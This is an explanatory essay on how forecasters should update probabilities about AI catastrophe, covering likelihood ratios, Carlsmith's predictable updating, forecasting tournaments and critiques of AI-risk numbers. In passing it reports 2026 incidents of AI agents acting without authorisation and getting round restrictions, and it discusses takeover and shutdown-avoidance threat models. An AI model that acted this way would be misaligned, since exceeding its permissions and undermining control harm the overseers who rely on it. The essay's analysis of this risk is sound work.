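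This follows from the definition of conditional probability. Both probabilities on the left are fractions with P(E) underneath, so P(E) cancels.

Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 2) turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 9, or 18%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 turns them into 5 to 9, or 36%. Someone who receives both gets 10 to 9, or 53%, but only if the two pieces are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Two newspaper reports of the same leaked memo aren't independent in this way. If the memo has a likelihood ratio of 5, a reader who counts it twice will end up at 74% instead of 36%.

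How many percentage points an estimate moves also depends on where it starts. A likelihood ratio of 5 moves one person from 1% to 5% and another from 50% to 83%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still have very different estimates after taking it into account.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, did things nobody had authorised. Suppose three forecasters had each put a 10% chance on AI being hard to make safe. How much each should change that estimate after the disclosures depends on what they had expected beforehand.

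| Forecaster | Chance of such incidents if AI is hard to make safe | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| Ben | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Cleo | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |

Ana had put the overall chance of the incidents at only 14%, so they surprised her and she changes her estimate a lot. Cleo expected agents to break rules sometimes however well the technology turned out, so she has no reason to change hers.

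Such a move has an upper limit. H and E together can't be more probable than H alone, so P(H | E) is at most P(H) / P(E). Someone who gave H 50% and was 90% sure the incidents would happen can't go above 56%. Worried people who predicted the incidents were right about them, but the incidents shouldn't make them much more worried.

How far an estimate should move depends heavily on how the forecaster describes the evidence. With so many agents at work, it was nearly certain that one would do something unauthorised, so that fact alone should change the estimate little. It was much less certain how hard the agents would try to get round restrictions and how quickly their makers would notice, so those details could have likelihood ratios well above or below 1. People also learn only about the incidents that companies detect and disclose, and a company that discloses many may just be looking harder.

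A change in one belief also changes the beliefs that depend on it, but by less. Suppose Ana gives an unfriendly first AGI a 50% chance if AI is hard to make safe and a 10% chance if it isn't. When her probability that AI is hard to make safe rises from 10% to 36%, her probability of an unfriendly first AGI rises from 14% to 24%. If she also thinks the incidents will frighten companies into taking more precautions, and so lowers the 50% to 30%, her probability of an unfriendly first AGI rises only to 17%.

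### The average of one's future beliefs

Before the incidents, Ben gave them a 63% chance of happening. If they happened, he would go to 14%. If they didn't, his odds would be 1/9 × 0.1/0.4, or 1 to 36, and he would drop to just under 3%. The average of these two future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, is the 10% he started with. The law of total probability guarantees this for any evidence and any coherent person:

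P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

So a person's expected future probability has to equal their present one. If Ben thought his probability for H would average 20% next year, he would expect a one-dollar ticket on H to be worth 20 cents to him then, and he'd have no reason to sell it for 10 cents now.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. Christiano, for example, gives a 4% probability of a loss of control within one year and 15% within three. If none has happened by September 2027, his probability of one by September 2029 should fall to about 11.5%, unless he has learned something else. He can therefore be 96% sure that his estimate will fall at the end of the first year. There is a 4% chance that control will have been lost by then, which would raise the probability to 100%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is his original 15%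 (0.96 × 11.5% + 0.04 × 100%).

### Predictable worry

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith applied this rule to people who are calm about AI now but will be alarmed when they see more capable systems. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is, and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

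Carlsmith thinks people go wrong because a distant machine doesn't frighten them. Asked how likely they would consider catastrophe if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart, they might guess 20%, which makes their present probability 18%. Then they use the model and find that their probability is 50%. Before using it, they might have agreed that if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart, they would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens. They expected the ticket to be worth $20 to them, but it is now worth $50.

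Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. His 2021 estimates, 5% for catastrophe and 65% for the relevant kind of AI, imply about an 8% risk of catastrophe if people build that AI. On reflection, he expected to be more frightened than that when he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

Expecting to be more afraid later isn't always a reason to be more afraid now. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a flying phobia who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate today, because they expect their estimate on the plane to be wrong. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more evidence by then. A critic who thinks impressive demonstrations scare people out of proportion could reject his advice while accepting his mathematics.

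The rule also limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. A coherent person gives at most a 1/x chance that their probability will rise x-fold. If someone at 1% thought they had a 20% chance of later being at 10%, their expected future probability would be at least 2%, so their current estimate should be too. Carlsmith's most extreme example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate can coherently give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Thorstad also doubted that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound, so he may not have meant his number to support this kind of inference.

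The same limit applies to many ordinary reasons for calm. Someone might put the risk below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. But if they give such a paper a 10% chance of appearing within ten years, and reading it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99%.

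One can also derive a current estimate from the estimates one expects to hold after investigating. In a comment on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a reader considered dangers that seem vaguely plausible at first. He guessed that after investigation he would assign a probability of 1% to about 99% of them and be certain of the other 1%. His estimate for a new danger should therefore be about 2%, well below 10%. Another reader replied that small changes to these guesses would bring the estimate back up to 10%. For example, if 9% of the dangers turned out to be certain, it would be about 10%.

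### When worry should rise

Carlsmith's essay also describes a case, suggested by Katja Grace, in which a person should expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead. You will probably see no sign, and if you don't, your risk of death rises to 10%.

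A person who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless is in a similar position. Their worry should rise as AGI gets closer, and fall only when they learn that the system is safe. But the rise should be small, as in the boat example, where it is a quarter. Someone who goes from 8% to 50% when the sign fails to appear needs a further reason, such as hearing an unexpected roar.

This pattern requires evidence about danger to come late. Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher who said in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. This violates the law of total probability. If a sign of deceptive behaviour in AI systems would raise the researcher's probability, a search that finds no such sign has to lower it, if only slightly.

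Carlsmith warns against taking these rules too literally. Nobody has a full list of possible future evidence with a probability for each item. A person who moves from one in five million to 20% may have started with a bad estimate, not received extraordinary evidence. In that case, he thinks they should say "oops" and keep the new number rather than lower it to look consistent. The rules still help find the mistake, because a large change without surprising evidence means that either the old number or the new one was wrong.

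### A sceptic and a cyberattack

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, imagined two forecasters in a 2024 defence of stating probabilities for AI risk. A sceptic puts the risk at one in a million, and a worried forecaster puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would move to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried forecaster gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%.

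The worried forecaster's numbers are coherent. Cases with an attack contribute 0.8 × 0.102 = 0.0816 to the total of 0.1, which leaves 0.0184 for the 20% of cases without one. So if no attack comes, the forecaster's estimate should drop to 0.0184 / 0.2 = 9.2%.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent with the law of total probability. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a risk of one in a thousand if it happens, gives ten in a million, but the sceptic's total probability is only one in a million. With a 1% chance of the attack, the sceptic can move to at most one in ten thousand after it, and only if the risk without an attack is zero. To keep the jump to one in a thousand, the sceptic must either start at ten in a million or more, or give the attack a chance of at most 0.1%.

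Hickman described the sceptic's move from one in a million to one in a thousand as tenfold, but it is a thousandfold rise. This may have been a slip, since a tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been coherent. It doesn't affect her main point that a person's reaction to an event reveals how much they expected it. But if a professional can write down an impossible update without noticing, other people's updates on very small probabilities probably need checking too.

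### How much a belief should move

Outsiders usually can't see what evidence a person received, so they can't check each update with Bayes's rule. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only the person's sequence of probabilities. Uncertainty is measured as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a person who follows Bayes's rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

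In one example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants two heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 3/16.

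A Bayesian who starts at 10% on an AI catastrophe has an uncertainty of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9), so their expected movement can't be more than 0.09, however often they update. Carlsmith reports that many people, himself included, have days when disaster seems hard to avoid and others when the argument for it sounds far-fetched. Suppose such a person moves every month from 10% to 50% or back. Each move adds 0.16 (0.4 squared), for a total movement of 1.92 in a year. A Bayesian who started at 10% would have less than a 5% chance of moving that much, because otherwise their expected movement would be above 0.09. Grace thinks such swings happen because people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If she's right, the person would do better to average their estimates from good and bad days than to report the current day's estimate.

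Smaller swings are harder to fault. Someone who went from 10% to 30% and back once a year would add 0.08 of movement each year, and could continue for more than twenty years before failing the test at the same level. The test can also barely detect slow drift. A person who climbs from 10% to 90% in 80 steps of one point has a movement of only 0.008 and ends with the same uncertainty they started with. Carlsmith's limit suits that case better, because a person at 10% should give at most a one-in-nine chance to ever reaching 90%.

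Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't work for dates. Someone's expected year for AGI can jump back and forth by decades without showing irrationality, because dates have no fixed scale like 0 to 1 for judging the jumps.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts showed about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. After removing rapid fluctuations, Augenblick and Rabin found that prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

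People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence about whether the first AGI will be unfriendly. If the pattern holds there, people revise their estimates too much after each product launch or resignation, and too little after the rare event that is strong evidence.

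### Two months of argument

The most thorough attempt to get people to update on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned, and reported the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

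They were estimating the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), defines such a catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need nearly eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

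Even the small convergence was partly due to events outside the project. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Like Ana's 17%, their new estimates took account of how people react to alarming news.

The institute also asked participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

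That is a small reduction, and the rule about expected future belief helps to explain it. Suppose a worried person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both give METR a 20% chance of finding such a model. If METR finds one, their estimates would rise to 45% and 4.2%. If it doesn't, they would fall to 20% and 0.2%. Both sets of numbers are coherent. The gap would be either 40.8 or 19.8 points, and the average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 24 points, the same as now. People who agree on how likely a result is can't expect it to bring them closer in percentage points, so a crux narrows the gap on average only if they also disagree about how it will turn out.

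The two groups agreed about much of the future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would lead to one of a set of bad outcomes, including extinction and very low human well-being, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

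The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of AI seeking power would change their estimates. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. If the sceptics meant what they said, the incidents of 2026 should have changed their estimates more than those of the concerned group, who had expected something of the kind. Neither group expected to learn much from near-term economic effects.

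Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar division by a different method. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. They differed in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what, such as whether people could recover from a failure to control an AI. Such differences lead two people to assign different likelihood ratios to the same incident. However, the guests' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and the sample contains only people one host invited.

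### An evening at Harvard

The survey by Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a much shorter discussion. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. People filled in the same anonymous survey before and after, choosing one of seven bands for the probability of disaster. Afterwards they also reported how much they had already known about the subject.

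Of the 89 people with matched answers, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
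| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had similar estimates when they arrived, so the differences between them arose during the evening. Bayes's rule roughly predicts this, since arguments a person already knows shouldn't change their estimate again. But people who have held a view for years may also be less willing to change it, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support a conclusion about experts.

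Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. This ratio compares the hypothesis that audience members who changed their answer had an 83% chance of moving up with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move up or down. It is strong evidence that the event raised people's estimates, but it is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

People also became more confident, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same result.

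### What persuasion studies can show

Studies of this kind measure how much people changed their estimates. Judging whether they were right to do so requires knowing how strong the arguments they heard were, which the two sides disagree about. The Harvard audience may have been right to raise its estimates and the superforecasters wrong to keep theirs, or the reverse.

A reader of the institute's summary argued that the superforecasters' reaction is itself evidence, because an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to remain unpersuaded if the argument was sound. Many of the sceptics distrusted multi-step arguments in general, so they might well have remained unpersuaded whether or not this one was sound. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Their distrust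 may be justified, but then the evidence is the poor record of long arguments, and the experiment adds little to it.

A lack of convergence also doesn't show that the participants were unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

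Better-designed studies could test some aspects of whether people update correctly. People who know they are about to hear the case for danger should expect their probability to be the same afterwards, on average. The rise in the Harvard audience's estimates doesn't break this rule, because all 89 people heard the same speaker at one event, and he may have been more convincing than they had reason to expect. If estimates rose across dozens of such events with different speakers, the rise would be much harder to reconcile with the rule. Researchers could also randomly assign people to hear only the case for danger or only the case against it. If, over many speakers, both groups moved towards the side they heard, they would be failing to allow for having heard only one side.

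### Checking a forecaster's reasons

An observer can also check whether the reasons someone gives for a new estimate are strong enough to explain the change. On Metaculus, Anthropic's chance of building the first AGI rose from 18.2% in late 2025 to 26.4% in June 2026. A single forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 to make that change. Good test results for Anthropic's models might have that ratio, but in Epoch AI's record the current leader was a poor guide to the leader a year later, which suggests a smaller one. Part of the rise may also come from new forecasters joining the question.

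In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. In September 2026, he put the chance of a takeover within three years at 15%, citing the recent pace of AI progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. He thought AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. He also took recent incidents as a sign that AI agents trained to maximise reward might try to undermine human control.

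The estimates can be compared if we assume that a takeover and a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control are the same event, and that in 2023 he was nearly certain powerful AI would arrive eventually. If his view of the danger hasn't changed from the 22% he gave then, his estimate of 15% within three years requires about a 68% chance (0.15 / 0.22) that such AI arrives early enough to take over in that time. That is possible, but high for someone who calls his own timing forecast extremely uncertain. If he gives early arrival only a 50% chance, his estimate implies a 30% risk of takeover given early arrival, and moving from 22% to 30% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

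So his reasons are strong enough to explain the numbers. Faster progress could account for most of the 15% by making a risk he already believed in arrive sooner, without raising the total risk. The incidents would need only a modest likelihood ratio to explain the rest. The continued difficulty of alignment is his weakest reason for changing his estimate, because someone who gave takeover a 22% chance in 2023 presumably expected alignment to stay difficult.

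His next estimate will be easier to check. If no loss of control has happened by September 2027 and he still gives 15% for the period ending in September 2029, he will need to cite new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, because the passage of time alone should have lowered his estimate to 11.5%.

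## The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

Ana can use Bayes's rule to get from 10% to 36%, but the rule doesn't justify starting at 10%. Critics of AI estimates have made this point since 2010. If the evidence doesn't favour 10% over 1% or 40%, then 10% is arbitrary, and so is any number calculated from it.

### Kruel's request

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, was the contributor who asked the Singularity Institute for its probabilities. His earlier post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, had drawn hundreds of comments. In it, he complained that the institute's estimates seemed to rest on one another rather than on any data, and called them a castle in the air.

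On 1 November 2010 he asked the institute, or someone it had convinced, to set out mathematically why friendly AI should be the top priority, and to explain how it had arrived at its numbers "and not others". He wanted the calculation to cover the chance of gradual progress instead of an intelligence explosion, the chance that a new AI would be unfriendly, and the possible harm from slowing research down. He also wanted it to account for most AI scientists' disagreement with the institute.

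The reader who told him the factors would still be guesses explained that there would be no data until it was clear whether AGI had destroyed humanity. The reader also suspected that the institute withheld its numbers because rough estimates would only give opponents something to attack.

Kruel answered that he wanted a formula with variables, so that readers could put in their own values and compare unfriendly AI with other dangers, such as global warming. He didn't need numbers that would survive academic review. He also asked whether, if a danger could warrant concern without numbers, people should worry just as much about occultists trying to summon supernatural powers.

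Another reader thought a formula would add nothing, because if the inputs are made up, so is the output. The output is indeed no better as evidence than the inputs, since a formula can't provide a reason to believe them. But a formula can still show that the inputs contradict each other.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had publicly criticised the institute, predicted that Kruel's exercise would give a very broad spread of probabilities for the conclusion, because the premises were uncertain. He thought the result would therefore support neither the institute's alarm nor complacency.

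Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, had already defended stating probabilities as numbers on a mailing list that July. Kruel quoted only the beginning of Anissimov's remark, in which he told people to stop taking the numbers so seriously, and a reader supplied the rest. Anissimov valued experts who gave probabilities because others could record them, check them and update them with evidence. People can't do this with a phrase like "pretty likely" until somebody turns it into a number.

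Updating corrects an arbitrary starting point only if enough evidence arrives. *EAs should use less Bayesian reasoning* gives the example of someone who starts with a 10% chance that a pandemic will kill more than a billion people this century, when the right figure is one in ten million. They would need about 20 independent pieces of evidence to get there, each twice as likely if no such pandemic is coming as if one is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, two months of argument moved the sceptics' median estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%. At that rate, people's starting points will largely determine their estimates for a long time.

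### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They republished the essay in October 2026, when estimates of AI risk were getting far more public attention. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence rather than accept the number. They think people forget to do this with AI risk because most published probabilities do come from a sound method.

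Their argument runs as follows:

1. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, with a theory, or with personal judgement.
2. No past cases are similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
3. No theory of AI progress and its control is good enough to calculate the risk.
4. What remains is a guess, and stating it as a number makes it look like a measurement.

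They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates. They object to the quality of the evidence, which they accept could improve. They don't claim that giving probabilities to unique events is wrong in principle, and they don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity.

### Past cases

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers form a reference class, and choosing one is difficult even with good data. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so the two frequencies support opposite predictions about whether living there would be good for him. Hájek has argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability, including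 degrees of belief, because a probability always depends on which facts one takes into account.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that analysts always choose a reference class by intuition. They quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, states' withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Tetlock concluded that past cases can help forecast even events that look unprecedented.

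The disagreement is about how well the available reference classes fit. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that using a different set of past data might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties: whether anyone can build an AI far more capable than people, and whether its makers would lose control of it.

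Readers of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that first published the essay, suggested other reference classes. One proposed encounters between peoples at very different levels of development, such as Romans and Britons or Spaniards and Aztecs, in which the more powerful side won. Another thought AI doom looked like the prophecies of apocalyptic cults. Based on the first class, a very capable AI would probably prevail over people, while based on the second, the probability of doom is near zero because all such prophecies have failed so far.

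The encounters would at best give a conditional probability, since the reader who proposed them applied them only once AI is both smarter than people and separate from them. They are also examples of defeat more than extinction, as the Britons survived Roman rule. The larger problem is that the two answers differ almost entirely because of the choice of reference class, and the person choosing usually already has a view about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise therefore holds up well for extinction.

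The objection is weaker for the question of which project will be first. Companies have competed to build new technologies many times, and Epoch AI's index records who has led so far. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones, although they warn about definitions. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

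The estimate also depends on how safe the project's system would be, so better evidence about the race is not enough to make it precise. Suppose a forecaster can narrow a project's chance of being first to between 25% and 35%, but the risk from its system only to between 0.1% and 10%. Multiplying the two gives an estimate between 0.025% and 3.5%. The upper figure is 140 times the lower, and nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the system's risk.

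### Theories

A forecaster with a good enough theory doesn't need similar past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with models that predict AGI by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain. They consider those assumptions much shakier, and the models don't address loss of control.

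But the asteroid case also depends on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that anyone assessing a risk must allow for errors in the assessment. They add that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. Suppose an asteroid model gives a risk of one in a million. If there is a 0.1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the risk is 1% in that case, the total risk is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from a guess about the model's error. Scientists understand the physics well enough to defend a much smaller allowance for error, but they still have to judge how large it should be.

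A large amount of data also doesn't guarantee a usable theory. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives the example of a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths per attack follows a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and the extension covers a further factor of ten million, so a very slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

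Even for asteroids, titotal notes, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect one. Any estimate of extinction risk that includes human responses has a part that is similarly hard to estimate. That part is larger for AI, because people's choices also determine whether the danger exists at all.

### Guesses and why they differ

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate personal judgement, which replaces the third premise, with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts, including of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and trying to persuade one another.

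| Group | Lower quarter ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants also gave their reasons. Some thought an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they say it draws on no special knowledge, so the forecasters' hunches deserve no more trust than anyone else's.

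This goes somewhat further than the evidence. A wide spread shows that most of the estimates must be far from the right one, but not that the reasons behind them are all equally bad. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, cites studies in which people who often use probabilities are well calibrated, so that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Superforecasters are more accurate when they give figures like 23% instead of rounding to 20%. These people were also using judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that training improves forecasts only where useful evidence exists, so skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

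Precise figures for AI risk are harder to defend. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives an estimate about five times the 3.38% in an article the same person wrote just over a year earlier. When an estimate changes that much in a year, its second decimal place means little.

titotal looks at why the guesses differ so much. In one survey of experts about extinction within five years, the answers ran from one in 100 billion to one in ten. One cause is that probabilities have no natural limits apart from 0 and 1. A person who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion. A small probability has no such floor. Slate Star Codex, Alexander's earlier blog, discusses a journalist's suggestion that a person's chance of affecting AI risk might be as low as 10⁻⁶⁷.

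Wording can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, participants first read examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median was one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. titotal attributes the change to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen. Ordinary percentages may also anchor people, since few would write 0.00001%. The result suggests that many of these participants had no settled degree of belief. People who have studied AI for years probably have firmer opinions, so a change of format might not move their answers as far.

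titotal also warns about a common form of modesty. Asked about a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, a person who knows little about volcanoes may say 5%, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the modest answer is 700 times too high. Ignorance of a subject isn't a reason to give every claim about it at least a few per cent. This is a fair warning to people who defend a minimum estimate for AI risk by appealing only to uncertainty.

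Breaking the question into factors can add to the spread. If six independent estimates are each typically off by a factor of two in either direction, their product is typically off by a factor of 2 raised to the square root of 6, or about 5.5. titotal thinks that estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they confuse people more than they inform them.

### Words instead of numbers

People who refuse to give a number still have to describe the risk somehow. Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that words such as "negligible" are also claims about probability, only vaguer. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes a test in which 23 NATO analysts converted phrases in intelligence reports into percentages, and one analyst took "probable" to mean 30% while another took it to mean 80%.

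Hickman is slightly unfair about "negligible", because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote only that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible. But they also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares two probabilities, and Hickman asks how much the risk would rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that numbers don't prevent misunderstanding either. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve that label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer a blunt statement in words.

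Khan's case can also be used against critics who call the numbers arbitrary. If she had only called herself an optimist, listeners would have wrongly taken her to mean that the risk was tiny. Her 15% may have been a guess, but it showed them that she thought the risk was larger.

Hickman's other example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which also had no obvious reference class. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021. Forecasters gave a 34% chance on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, one magazine reported that Russia probably wouldn't invade, and a broadcaster reported that it wouldn't. The changing forecast was more useful than the headlines. However, the forecasters had news of troop movements, and Hickman presumably chose the example because the forecasts turned out well.

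She also cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to predicting a modern US presidential election from only the contests before 1804. Acton still recommends trying, partly because it makes people ask which events would raise the risk, which is useful even if the estimate is inaccurate. This benefit supports making estimates as an exercise, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to how governments use the results.

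### Low estimates are guesses too

In a reader comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, but asked whether this also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He was happy for governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also check whether those policies help if the risk is high.

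An estimate from another reader of AI Snake Oil shows that low numbers can be as hard to justify as high ones. This reader put the chance of AI takeover at perhaps one in 10,000, and gave five factors when someone asked why:

- a 95% chance that people build AGI;
- a 65% chance that they build powerful AI agents before it becomes easy to make them safe;
- a 20% chance that the safety measures for those agents fail;
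- a 50% chance that the resulting AIs are able to take over;
- a 15% chance that no well-behaved AI stops them.

The product is 0.9%, about 90 times the reader's own estimate. The reader went lower because the idea resembles a doomsday cult's and because detailed predictions about the distant future usually fail. Both are general reasons to lower the estimate, but neither justifies dividing it by 90 rather than by 2.

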